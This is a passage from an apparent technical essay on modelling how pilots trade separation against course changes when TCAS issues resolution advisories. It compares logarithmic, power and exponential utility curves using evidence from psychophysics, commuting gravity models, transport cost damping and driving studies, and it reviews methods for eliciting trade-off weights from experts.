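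Yepes and Raviv (2022), in *Visual Looming from Motion Field and Surface Normals*, define looming as −ṙ/r and estimate it from a moving camera's images without knowing any distances. An object of width s at distance r fills an angle θ of about s/r when the angle is small. As the object approaches, the angle grows at the proportional rate θ̇/θ = −ṙ/r, and the unknown width cancels out. The psychologist David Lee proved that an observer could obtain the time to contact from this rate of expansion, as *Perceiving Collision Impacts in Alzheimer's Disease* describes. According to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, which draws on Lee's work, an organism can detect the ratio of closing speed to distance without being able to detect either one separately.

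A person could therefore respond to changes in log distance without judging a distance in feet, which is one reason to put a logarithm in a model of collision avoidance. This reason is weaker for the pilot formula, where the logarithm applies to the minimum separation over the whole encounter. If two aircraft are on course to collide, that minimum is zero whether contact is 5 seconds away or 40, so the term reflects urgency only through what the pilot can still do to change the separation.

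Researchers and engineers who use time to contact have also had to add constants to keep their formulas stable. Keil and López-Moliner (2012), in *Unifying Time to Contact Estimation and Collision Avoidance across Species*, point out that θ/θ̇ becomes erratic early in an approach, when the image is barely growing and small errors in θ̇ have large effects. They added a constant to the denominator, which made the ratio more stable. But the ratio no longer gave the time to contact, so they had to add a correction.

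TCAS has a constant of its own, a fixed distance called DMOD. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, gives the formula:

modified τ = −(r² − DMOD²) / (r ṙ)

Inside DMOD, the system sets the value to zero. The aim was to allow for an intruder that accelerates towards the aircraft. But when two aircraft approach each other slowly, the formula can underestimate the time to collision by more than 20 seconds, and TCAS may then issue an RA in the wrong direction. In simulations, more exact formulas resolved many of these encounters but slightly increased the overall risk, so Kuchar did not recommend them. The pilot's δ looks like a similar technical convenience, and it can also change which way an aircraft goes.

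### Trading separation against course changes

In the pilot formula, the logarithm competes with terms that are straight lines. Leaving the RA aside, a pilot will change vertical speed by x to increase separation from d to d′ if

α1 log((δ + d′) / (δ + d)) > α2 x

The largest change the pilot will accept is therefore α1/α2 times the logarithm of the ratio of the new distance to the old. With α1 = 30 and α2 = 1, the pilot would accept a change of up to 21 feet per second to double any distance, whether from 100 feet to 200, from 500 feet to 1,000, or from five miles to ten.

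The RA makes the pilot more willing to move in one direction than in the other. If α3 = 0.5 and a pilot in level flight receives an RA to climb at 25 feet per second, the pilot will accept a climb of up to 31 feet per second to double the separation, but a descent of at most 14 feet per second.

The formula makes a stranger prediction about how steeply pilots climb. Suppose the other aircraft is straight ahead at the same altitude and stays level. If the pilot climbs at speed a for the t seconds until the aircraft pass, the separation will be about at. Ignoring the offset and the RA, the pilot's utility is

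α1 log(at) − α2 a = α1 log a + α1 log t − α2 a

The time left appears only in α1 log t, which is the same for every climb rate a, so the best climb rate is α1/α2, or 30 feet per second, whether the pilot has 10 seconds or 30. If the modelled pilot is already 100 feet above the other aircraft, they climb more slowly when time is short, at 20 feet per second with 10 seconds left and about 27 with 30. A real pilot with less time would presumably climb faster.

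When the RA is added to the head-on case, one more foot per second at 25 feet per second adds 30/25 = 1.2 points through the separation term. The other two terms together subtract 0.5 points up to the RA's speed and 1.5 beyond it, so the pilot's best choice is to follow the RA exactly. The same formula that leads a pilot with no information to ignore the RA can lead a fully informed pilot to comply perfectly, if the pilot can find the best option.

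### When every term is a logarithm

Some modellers take the logarithm of every attribute, which gives the logarithm of a product in which each weight becomes a power:

w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ = log(x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ)

Economists call this Cobb–Douglas utility, and decision analysts use the same ranking in the weighted product model. In bargaining theory, the Nash product multiplies together each party's gain from an agreement compared with no agreement.

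Cobb–Douglas utility implies that a consumer spends a fixed share of their budget on each good. At the best allocation, the last euro spent on each good adds the same utility. If good i has price pᵢ, that euro adds wᵢ/(pᵢxᵢ), so the amount spent, pᵢxᵢ, is proportional to wᵢ. If the price doubles, the consumer buys half as much. The pilot in the head-on encounter similarly fixes the climb rate.

In a sum of logarithms, a score near zero on one attribute can outweigh all the others. Suppose someone choosing a flat scores price, size and quiet out of 10, with equal weights. One flat scores 5 on everything, and another scores 10 for price, 10 for size and 0.5 for quiet. The second flat has the higher plain sum, 20.5 to 15, but the first has the higher product, 125 to 50, and so the higher sum of logarithms. If the second flat scored zero for quiet, no score for price or size could make up for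 it. The Nash product is likewise higher for an agreement in which two people gain 20 each than for one in which they gain 1 and 200.

This may be the right model if the person cannot do without any of the attributes. But the ranking depends on where the modeller puts zero. Adding 2 to every score changes the products to 343 for the first flat and 360 for the second, which reverses their order. Changing the units does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies every option's product by the same factor. Modellers therefore don't need to rescale the attributes before combining them.

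The pilot formula has a logarithm only for separation, so only separation can dominate in this way. With the invented weights and δ = 1 foot, a pilot in level flight can lose at most 96 points by changing course and disobeying the RA, but loses 186 if separation falls from 500 feet to zero. If the modeller also took the logarithm of an obedience score that could approach zero, a pilot might accept a near-collision to avoid disobeying the RA.

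### Other curves

The reason Lee and Wolpert give for the logarithm, that separation matters more at close range, supports any curve that flattens with distance. Several of the standard ones belong to a single family,

u(d) = (d^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where η sets how quickly the value of extra distance declines. A straight line has η = 0, a square root has η = ½ and a reciprocal has η = 2. As η approaches 1, the formula approaches log d.

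The table compares these with an exponential curve and a threshold. The third column gives the gain from 1,000 to 1,100 feet as a percentage of the gain from 100 to 200. The last column gives the guaranteed distance that is as good as a 50% chance of 0 feet and a 50% chance of 1,000 feet.

| Term | At zero | Far gain relative to near gain | Very far away | Certain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
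| Linear: d | Finite | 100% | Keeps rising at the same rate | 500 feet |
| Power: √d | Finite, but infinitely steep | 37% | Keeps rising, ever more slowly | 250 feet |
| Logarithm: log(1 + d) | Finite only because of the offset | 14% | Keeps rising, more slowly than any power | 31 feet |
| Reciprocal: −1/(1 + d) | Finite only because of the offset | 2% | Levels off | 1 foot |
| Exponential: 1 − exp(−d/200) | Finite | 1% | Levels off | 137 feet |
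| Threshold: 1 if d is at least 500, otherwise 0 | Same as at any distance below 500 | No gain in either case | Flat | None |

The exponential curve gives zero distance a milder penalty than the logarithm does, but levels off much sooner. So a modeller can decide separately how bad a collision is and how soon extra distance stops mattering, which the single number η does not allow. With a threshold at 500 feet, the pilot prefers any certain distance of 500 feet or more to the gamble, and the gamble to any shorter certain distance, so no certain distance is exactly as good as the gamble.

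Lee and Wolpert score the safety of the whole system with a linear function of distance and a threshold for near-collisions, so their regulator can disagree with their pilot. Given a choice between passing 600 feet above the other aircraft for certain and an even chance of passing 150 or 2,000 feet above it, the regulator would prefer the gamble, because its average distance is 1,075 feet. A pilot with δ = 1 foot would prefer the certain 600 feet, because the logarithm makes the gamble only as good as a certain 549 feet.

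A common objection to the logarithm is that it keeps adding points for extra distance, even when the aircraft are already far apart. In the earlier example, a false alarm meant that the aircraft would pass at 2,000 feet whatever the pilot did. Suppose instead that climbing increases this to 2,750 feet. The logarithm then adds 9.5 points for room the pilot doesn't need, which offsets most of the 12.5 points they lose by leaving their course. The pilot would now start to climb when the chance of a real threat reached 8%, rather than 26%, so the model would predict far more compliance for a reason unrelated to safety.

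A pilot climbing at 25 feet per second would gain the 750 feet in this example in half a minute, so the logarithm's behaviour matters even if pilots have only seconds to manoeuvre and can't create miles of separation. The modeller could fix the problem by capping d at some comfortable distance, such as 2,000 feet, beyond which more room adds no utility. That would restore the 26% threshold, but the modeller would have to justify the choice of cap.

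Other modellers use a curve that flattens at both ends. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, describe how strongly two walkers avoid each other with an interaction energy based on their time to collision τ, a formula they fitted to recorded walking paths:

E(τ) = (k/τ²) exp(−τ/τ₀)

Here k is a constant that sets the units, and τ₀ is about 3 seconds. Below about 0.2 seconds the energy stops rising, probably because people can't react any faster. If a modeller treats −E as a utility, raising τ from 1 second to 2 adds 0.59k, from 2 to 4 adds 0.11k, and from 4 to 8 adds only 0.015k. A logarithm of τ would add the same amount for each doubling. *Body and mind* (2022) uses the same formula in a model of pedestrians distracted by their phones, but counts only the most imminent collision.

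Karamouzas and colleagues recovered the energy from the data by assuming that a situation with energy E occurs with a frequency proportional to exp(−E/E₀), where E₀ is a constant for each scene. This has the same form as the logit rule, with −E as the utility and 1/E₀ as λ, but it describes how often situations occur in a crowd rather than how one person chooses between options.

How pilots respond to time pressure could help decide between the curves. In the head-on encounter, with the same linear penalty for changing course, the best climb rate is proportional to t raised to the power (1 − η)/η. When the time left is halved, a pilot with a square-root term climbs half as steeply, one with a logarithm climbs at the same rate, and one with a reciprocal climbs 41% more steeply. A pilot who only wants to reach a threshold has to climb twice as steeply. If pilots climb more steeply when they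 have less time, and neither the RA nor the limits of the aircraft explain it, the logarithm is too flat near zero or the penalty for changing course is not linear.

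## Evidence for and against logarithmic sensitivity

Lee and Wolpert's reason for using a logarithm supports many other curves equally well. Two older arguments, one about the value of money and the other about the strength of sensations, favour the logarithm in particular, but neither was about keeping a safe distance.

### Money and sensation

Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738 to explain why people will pay very little for a gamble whose expected prize is infinite. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected prize, which therefore has no limit. Bernoulli assumed that the value of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. Adding up these gains gives a logarithmic utility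 function, under which a player with no other money would value the game at exactly 2 ducats.

The gamble is a good argument for a curve that flattens, but curves other than the logarithm also solve the puzzle. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested a square root, which values the game at about 2.9 ducats. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted power functions to the choices of 25 students in 1992, the median exponent was 0.88. At that exponent, winning $200 is worth 1.84 times as much as winning $100, compared with 1.15 times for a logarithm of the winnings with a $1 offset. Their curve flattens so little partly because, in their theory, some of people's caution comes from the way they weigh probabilities.

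Gustav Fechner applied the logarithm to sensation in 1860. Ernst Weber had found that the smallest increase a person can notice is proportional to the stimulus, so someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 102 needs 204 grams to notice a change from 200. Fechner added the assumption that all just-noticeable steps feel equally large, which makes sensation grow as the logarithm of the stimulus. Dzhafarov and Colonius, who reconstruct his reasoning in modern terms, point out that his book contains two separate derivations of the law.

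A century later, the American psychologist S. S. Stevens argued for a power function instead:

S = kIⁿ

Here I is the physical intensity, S is the strength of the sensation, k is a constant and n is an exponent that differs between senses. Stevens used magnitude estimation, in which the experimenter assigns a number, such as 10, to a reference stimulus and participants rate other stimuli relative to it. Kondoh (2019), in *Development of Individually Tailored Risk Feeling Formula Based on Drivers' Perception-Action System*, lists some of Stevens's exponents, including 0.33 for brightness and 3.5 for electric shock. At 3.5, doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong, and a logarithmic function can't produce this accelerating growth. However, magnitude estimation requires people to judge how many times stronger one stimulus is than another, and *On the difficulty to think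 in ratios* describes a bias in the method.

### How people see distance

Distances don't look logarithmic to people, so eyesight alone can't explain the curve in the pilot formula. Wiest and Bell reviewed 70 studies of distance estimation in 1985, and Radvansky, Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin (1995), in *Uncertainty in estimating distances from memory*, report the average exponents: 1.08 when people could see the distance, 0.91 when they had to remember it, and 0.75 when they had to infer it from things they had seen at different times.

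If utility were proportional to perceived distance, going from 1,000 to 1,100 feet would be worth 117% as much as going from 100 to 200 feet for a person with an exponent of 1.08. It would be worth 84% as much with an exponent of 0.91 and 61% as much with 0.75. The logarithm gave 14% in the earlier table. Perception therefore accounts for little of the curve, and most of it would have to come from what people fear or want.

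Single studies vary a good deal around these averages. *The effect of navigation method and visual display on distance perception* cites exponents from about 0.6 to 1.5 for spoken estimates in natural settings. In *The visual perception of long outdoor distances*, 16 observers adjusted a series of cones until the gaps between them looked equal. A typical observer left larger gaps further away, which implies that far distances looked compressed to that person. But even an exponent of 0.6 gives 45% in the comparison above, still well short of a logarithm.

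Radvansky and colleagues attribute the lower exponents for remembered distances to guessing. People who cannot recall a distance guess something near the average of those they have seen, so they overestimate short distances and underestimate long ones. A pilot with a poor view of the other aircraft might do the same. If so, a modeller should include this compression in the pilot's beliefs about where the aircraft are rather than in the utility function.

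Weber's finding may still hold for distance. Kondoh cites experiments in which drivers needed a larger change to notice a difference in a long gap than in a short one, and also cites Stevens's result that stationary people judge distance almost proportionally. If both are right, Fechner's extra assumption fails for distance, because a just-noticeable change is a larger step in perceived distance when the object is far away. A pilot may choose almost at random between 2,000 and 2,050 feet because they can't tell them apart, even if they care about each foot as much as they would at close range.

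*Action Effects on Visual Perception of Distances*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies with 1,035 participants, found that constraints such as the effort of covering a distance also had a small effect on people's estimates of that distance, about 0.29 standard deviations. Some researchers suspect that participants were partly giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Distance in people's choices

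Choices offer a more direct test, because the logit rule turns different curves into different patterns of behaviour. Suppose that people choose where to work, and that mⱼ is the number of jobs in town j and dⱼ its distance. With λ = 1, a utility of log mⱼ − β log dⱼ gives

P(j) ∝ mⱼ dⱼ^(−β)

while a utility of log mⱼ − βdⱼ gives

P(j) ∝ mⱼ exp(−βdⱼ)

The first is a power-law decline, in which doubling the distance always divides a town's chances by the same number. The second is an exponential decline, in which each extra kilometre divides them by the same number. Suppose two towns have equally many jobs, one 5 kilometres away and the other 10, and the further one attracts a quarter as many commuters. If the same two towns were 50 and 100 kilometres away, the further one would still attract a quarter as many under a power law, but only about a millionth as many under an exponential decline.

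Geographers call formulas of this kind gravity models, after Newton's law. According to *Multiple gravity laws for human mobility within cities* (2023), the exponent β usually lies between 0.5 and 3, so doubling the distance reduces travel by 29% to 88%. Researchers also use exponential declines, and mixtures of exponentials and power laws. *Systematic comparison of trip distribution laws and models* (2015) fits both pure forms to commuting data from eight places, including data on 18 million commuters in England and Wales, because the shape of the decline can change between datasets.

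Direct comparisons of power-law and exponential distance decay have given conflicting results. *The Distance-Decay Function of Geographical Gravity Model* (2015) used regressions on roughly 800 freight flows between Chinese regions in 2000 and found that a power law explained 62% of the variation and an exponential 55%. *A universal model for mobility and migration patterns* (2011) also found smaller errors with a power law every time. However, *Generating French virtual commuting network at municipality level* (2011) simulated commuters' choices of workplace and found that an exponential better reproduced the observed spread of commuting distances in the Auvergne region.

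The way researchers measure errors may influence the result. *A universal model for mobility and migration patterns* compares the logarithms of predicted and actual trip numbers, which excludes pairs of places with no trips because zero has no logarithm. Only 1.65% of the possible pairs in its commuting data had any commuters travelling between them. Many of the empty pairs are presumably far apart, so excluding them removes much of the evidence for a steep decline in trips with distance.

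Even a perfect power law would not show that each person's utility is logarithmic. Suppose that everyone has a straight-line distance term, but that the weight β varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a common skewed curve for positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. The average of exp(−βd) over all of them is

(1 + d/b)^(−a)

One person with the utility −a log(b + d) would produce the same decline, ignoring the denominator of the logit rule, which also differs between people. A group of people with linear distance terms can therefore look like a single person with a logarithmic term and an offset of b. The same could happen with pilots if a modeller fits one utility function to all of them.

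### Cost damping

Travellers tend to respond less to an extra euro or minute when the journey is already long or expensive, which transport planners call cost damping. The team behind the Dutch National Model encountered it in the 1980s. With a linear cost term, the model predicted that higher petrol prices would affect long trips much more than short ones, but past price rises seemed to have affected all distances about equally.

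Rich and Mabit (2016), in *Cost damping and functional form in transport models*, give the formulas that explain the difference. Under the logit rule, a 1% rise in an option's cost x changes its probability P by ax(1 − P)% if cost enters the utility as ax, and by b(1 − P)% if it enters as b log x. With linear cost, a trip that costs ten times as much is ten times as sensitive to the same percentage rise, if P is equal. The Dutch team tried the logarithm of cost plus 1 guilder, which fitted better for all five travel purposes they modelled. John Bates, a consultant who advised on later versions of the model, describes the Dutch team's work in the UK Department for Transport's *An Essay on Cost Damping and Transport User Benefits* (2025).

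The Dutch modellers also had trouble with the offset. When they revised the model for 2010, they concluded that they could not properly justify its value, although it strongly influenced the predicted response to prices. They switched to a cost term that was linear below €2.72 and logarithmic above, and later to a weighted mixture of linear and logarithmic terms.

British modellers have also arrived at mixtures of linear and logarithmic terms. In a model of the West Midlands, the weight on the linear term was 0.45 for commuting and 0.1 for shopping, where 0 means a pure logarithm. These results can change with the data, as they did in a Manchester study. The best model of business trips fitted to household interviews used only the logarithm of cost. After the modellers added roadside and public transport surveys, they chose a linear cost term alone.

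Surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical faster and cheaper journeys provide a finer measure. If the utility function is logarithmic in cost, the effect of one extra euro is proportional to the journey's cost to the power −1, whereas if it is linear, the power is 0. The table gives estimates of this power for car journeys from the Department for Transport essay, without the minus signs.

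| Survey | Journeys | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | | 0 | 0 |
| UK, 2003 reanalysis | Commuting | 0.42 | No significant effect |
| UK, 2003 reanalysis | Other non-work | 0.32 | No significant effect |
| Netherlands, 2007–13 | Commuting | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Netherlands, 2007–13 | Other non-work | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| UK, 2014 | Commuting | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| UK, 2014 | Other non-work | 1.05 | 0.93 |
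| Logarithm | | 1 | 1 |

Most of these estimates, which correspond to η in the family of curves described earlier, fall between the straight line and the logarithm, and the earlier ones are closer to the line. The 2014 estimates for cost and time are so closely correlated that the difference between them is more reliable than either one. The exponents come from comparing people whose usual journeys differ, so they don't trace any one person's curve. In the 2003 reanalysis, a logarithm of the costs on offer fitted quite badly, and people's sensitivity depended more on what their usual journey cost.

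Rail data support the same conclusion as the surveys. Daly, Sanko and Wardman (2017) note in *Cost and time damping* that the response to a given percentage rise in British rail fares varies rather little with trip length once urban and inter-urban trips are separated. If each extra pound always mattered equally, that response would grow strongly with distance.

Travellers' tastes are only one possible cause of damping. Rich and Mabit suggest that people may see every trip as having some start-up cost, which matters more for short trips. But they also mention that more people share a car on long trips, so each pays less than the model assumes, and that unexplained variation grows with distance, which makes choices look less sensitive. There may also be a selection effect, since people who pay a lot to travel tend to value their time at the destination highly. They add that damping is usually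 weak for short urban trips and can even be negative. Simple combinations of functions fitted more than 22,000 observed choices well, and sometimes better than the Box–Cox curve, which is another name for the η family.

### Distance as danger

Distance in driving experiments is more like a pilot's safety margin than the journey a commuter wants to shorten. In *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) put eight people in a driving simulator at a constant 25 metres per second. Obstacles appeared without warning between 25 and 175 metres ahead, at various positions across the road. In each of 308 trials, the driver called out a number for how much steering seemed necessary at that moment, and the simulator recorded how far they turned the wheel in the first second.

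Both responses fell with distance along the road, and a power function plus a constant fitted them well, with an average R² of 0.86 for the spoken numbers and 0.98 for the steering. These fits are weak evidence about how fear changes with distance. Kolekar and colleagues chose the power function because the data looked like Stevens's and did not compare it with a logarithm or an exponential. Each curve had three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only seven distances. The question was also about steering, and a nearer obstacle requires more steering whether or not the driver is afraid. To move sideways by a fixed amount in half the time, a car needs four times the sideways acceleration.

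The same researchers later used a different curve. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020), the driver's belief that the car might reach a point ahead declines as a parabola and ends at a fixed look-ahead time. They set the model's parameters from one volunteer's driving, and the model then reproduced trends that other researchers had reported in seven situations, including bends, parked cars and overtaking. A model's success at predicting behaviour is therefore weak evidence for its exact curve.

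In Kondoh's simulator experiment, ten drivers followed a car at 100 km/h with a constant gap of between 14 and 97 metres. They experienced two gaps in turn and said how many times riskier the second felt. Felt risk was almost exactly proportional to speed divided by distance. A second experiment varied the speed at a fixed gap of 20 metres and gave the same result. If a driver's utility is minus the felt risk, then utility follows the reciprocal curve, with η = 2. Closing from 40 metres to 20 is then twice as bad as closing from 80 to 40, whereas a logarithm makes them equally bad. The drivers judged ratios, so the criticism of Stevens's method also applies here.

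The energy formula that Karamouzas and colleagues fitted to walkers' paths is steeper still, with η = 3 when a collision is near. Studies of travel costs mostly support a curve gentler than the logarithm, while these studies of danger support a steeper one. A modeller who takes the logarithm from travel research may therefore understate how sharply a pilot's fear rises at close range.

Distance may not be the right attribute. *Modelling cyclists' comfort zones from obstacle avoidance manoeuvres* (2020) reports that, in field trials, cyclists who braked for an obstacle began braking further away when they were riding faster, at an almost constant time to collision. A curve based on distance alone would therefore have to change with speed.

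Nobody in these studies was in serious danger. Commuters lose time and money when they travel further, and they make the same choice often enough to learn from it. The drivers in the simulators could not be hurt, and in both Kolekar's and Kondoh's experiments the longest distance was only seven times the shortest. The pilot formula has to cover distances from a harmless 2,000 feet down to a collision, in an emergency that a pilot may meet once in a career. The choice of curve and offset changes the predictions most in the last few hundred feet before a collision, and none of these datasets contains a choice made that close to one.

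## Drawing trade-off weights from experts

Few people have chosen a manoeuvre a few hundred feet from a collision, so a modeller who wants weights for that situation may have to ask pilots what they would do. Lee and Wolpert's interviews produced three objectives and their order of importance, but not numerical weights. Decision analysts have several methods for turning such answers into numbers, each based on different assumptions about what the expert means.

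The interviewer usually starts with open questions, such as what goes through a pilot's mind when the alarm sounds, and then asks why each answer matters. A pilot may say they want to see the other aircraft. If they only want this in order to avoid it, a separate term for visibility would count safety twice. The modeller also has to find an attribute that measures each objective. Lee and Wolpert use the change in vertical speed as a proxy for lost time, fuel and effort, but people can misjudge how much such proxies matter. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe an experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the resulting illness, which was the underlying concern.

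The example below compares the methods for a pilot who names the three priorities from the interviews. The modeller considers separations from 100 to 2,000 feet, with changes of course and departures from the RA each ranging from 0 to 25 feet per second. The pilot's answers are all invented, and the calculations ignore the offset δ.

### Ratings and rankings

In direct rating, the pilot scores the importance of each objective from 0 to 100, and the modeller divides each score by the total. Scores of 100 for avoiding collision, 30 for staying on course and 15 for obeying TCAS become weights of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. In point allocation, the pilot divides exactly 100 points among the objectives. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012) report in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* that direct rating is more repeatable, because people allocating points also have to keep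 track of how many are left. In SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, the pilot gives 10 points to the least important objective and scores the others relative to it.

None of these methods requires the interviewer to mention ranges, and if they are left out, the modeller has to guess which ones the pilot had in mind. To calculate the weights in the pilot formula, the modeller divides each objective's points by how much its attribute's term varies over the range. Going from 100 to 2,000 feet raises the logarithm by log 20, or about 3.0, so α1 is proportional to 100/3.0 and α2 to 30/25. That makes α1/α2 about 28 feet per second. If the pilot was thinking of separations up to 10,000 feet, the same points give a ratio of about 18. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an everyday example. Someone may say a high salary is their most important goal and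 still turn down a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more but is otherwise worse.

Ranking the objectives is easier than scoring them. The rank-order centroid then gives the objective in place i, out of n, the weight

wᵢ = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

With three objectives, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. They are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, assuming every such set is equally likely. A pilot who thinks avoiding collision is slightly more important than the other objectives therefore gets the same weights as one who thinks it is far more important. If the ranking refers to the ranges above, α1/α2 comes to 18 feet per second, although the pilot said nothing that implies that exact number. One practical advantage, according to Riabacke and colleagues, is that groups agree on a ranking more easily than on exact weights.

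### Asking for exchange rates

Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question:

1. The pilot imagines the worst level of every attribute, which here means passing at 100 feet after a course change of 25 feet per second that ends 25 feet per second away from the RA.
2. The pilot chooses the attribute they would most like to improve from its worst level to its best, and the interviewer gives that improvement 100 points.
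3. The pilot scores the other improvements relative to that one.

If the pilot again answers 100, 30 and 15, α1/α2 is 28 feet per second and α3/α2 is 0.5. These are true exchange rates if the pilot can judge when one improvement is worth 30% of another. The modeller still has to assume the shape of each curve between its two ends.

An indifference question spares the pilot from judging percentages. The interviewer describes two outcomes and adjusts one of them until the pilot finds them equally good. Suppose the aircraft will pass at 300 feet if the pilot holds course. What is the largest change of vertical speed the pilot would make in order to pass at 600 feet? The interviewer can keep the TCAS term out by setting the scene before any RA has sounded. If the pilot says 25 feet per second, then

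α1(log 600 − log 300) = 25α2

α1/α2 = 25 / log 2 ≈ 36 feet per second

Since a logarithm values every doubling of distance equally, the pilot should give the same answer for going from 1,000 feet to 2,000 as for any other doubling. Comparing the answers therefore tests whether the logarithm fits. As long as the utility function is a sum, the test works with any penalty that grows with the size of the course change, whether linear or not.

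Suppose the pilot says 10 feet per second for the longer distances. In the family of curves with exponent η, doubling a distance d adds utility in proportion to d^(1 − η). With a straight-line penalty, this gives

10/25 = (1000/300)^(1 − η)

and η is about 1.8. The pilot's concern would then rise more steeply at close range than a logarithm allows, as it did for Kondoh's drivers. But the pilot might instead object more to changing course when the aircraft are far apart anyway, in which case the terms should not simply be added. Two answers are not enough to separate these explanations.

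The interviewer can find α3 by comparing a climb with a descent. For a pilot in level flight with an RA to climb at 25 feet per second, each foot per second costs α2 − α3 in a climb and α2 + α3 in a descent. If x is the largest climb and y the largest descent that the pilot would accept for the same gain in separation, then

α3/α2 = (x − y) / (x + y)

provided that x is no more than 25. A pilot who would climb at 24 feet per second or descend at 8 to go from 500 feet to 700 has an α3 half as large as α2.

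Lottery questions introduce risk by asking the pilot to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. The gamble gives the best level on every attribute with probability p, and the worst level on every attribute otherwise. The certain outcome has separation at its best level and every other attribute at its worst. The p at which the pilot is indifferent is the constant k₁ in Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form, and similar questions give k₂ and k₃. A pilot with the weights from the earlier examples (α1 = 30, α2 = 1 and α3 = 0.5) would answer about 71%, 20% and 10%.

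Apart from rounding, those answers add up to 100%, as they must if the utility function is a sum. However, Riabacke and colleagues note that people often give guaranteed outcomes too much weight, which would raise every answer. The total could then exceed 100% even for a pilot whose utility function is a sum. A modeller who needs to predict choices under uncertainty has good reason to ask about lotteries, but has to check the answers for this effect.

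### Comparing objectives in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, the pilot compares two objectives at a time, saying which is more important and choosing a phrase for how much more. The modeller converts the phrase into a number from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the pilot rates avoiding collision 3 against staying on course and 5 against obeying TCAS, and rates staying on course 2 against obeying TCAS. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first and last imply that avoiding collision should rate 3 × 2 = 6 against obeying TCAS, not 5. The modeller can reconcile them by multiplying each objective's comparisons together, taking the cube root and scaling the results to sum to 1, which gives weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12.

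The nine-point scale limits what the pilot can express. Marttunen and colleagues report that the highest possible weight is 0.75 with four objectives and 0.50 with ten, even if the pilot rates one objective nine times as important as each of the others. Riabacke and colleagues add that the same phrase means different things to different people.

The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons. The expert picks the most and least important objectives, compares the most important with all the others, and compares all the others with the least important. The modeller then finds the weights that minimise the largest mismatch between their ratios and the expert's answers. With ten objectives this takes 17 comparisons, while comparing every pair in AHP takes 45. With three objectives both methods use the same comparisons, and the pilot's answers above give almost identical weights.

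Comparisons of importance don't yield exchange rates unless the expert has definite ranges in mind. Huang and Brunelli (2026), in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, therefore say that the questions in the best-worst method suit weights that express relative importance. They contrast that method with the best-worst tradeoff method of Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022), in which the expert answers indifference questions, so that the ratio of two weights is a rate of substitution. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that weights depend on the scales they multiply, including in AHP.

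### Why ranges have too little effect

If the modeller in the pilot example considers separations only up to 500 feet instead of 2,000, the logarithm rises by 1.6 over the range instead of 3.0. The pilot's score for separation should then fall by nearly half relative to the other two scores. If the pilot still answers 100, 30 and 15, their α1/α2 would appear to be 52 feet per second instead of 28, even though their preferences have not changed.

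Experiments show that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber measured this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) with an index that is 1 when weights respond to the range as the theory requires and 0 when they don't respond at all. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

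Gregory Fischer compared three methods in two experiments, reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation was that weights respond more to the range when people have to compare gains on one attribute with gains on another. On this evidence, a modeller who wants exchange rates should use trade-off questions, but still expect some error.

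People may have sensible reasons for ignoring a stated range. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded that their participants already had plausible ranges in mind and didn't want to change their weights in response to a rather artificial change in the options. Monat describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron that fit this account. The range had no effect in five of them, but it had a substantial effect in the sixth, which used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

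Monat shows how a partial adjustment can still lead to a bad choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three shortlisted cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the analyst scores the cheapest car 10 for price and the most expensive 0, the cheapest, a Cavalier, beats the most expensive, an Accord, by 7.0 to 3.0, although the Accord is better in every other respect. Full adjustment for the narrow price range puts the Accord ahead by 8.2 to 1.8. But if the buyer adjusts only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weights, the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

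Monat's remedy is to keep the importance weights unchanged and widen the scales. The buyer draws on their whole experience of such purchases to say what price would deserve a 0 and what price a 10, so small differences on the shortlist have little effect. This is a reasonable way to use the weights people have in their heads, though Riabacke and colleagues point out that people find it hard to identify the ends of such a scale. A pilot would find it even harder, because the worst separation is zero and the value given to zero separation depends on the offset.

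### Splitting an objective

A modeller could split "stay on course" into separate objectives for time, fuel and effort. Their combined weight should equal the weight of the original objective, but in experiments it is usually larger. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which participants weighted three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. They gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were divided in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from participants' judgements of whole options.

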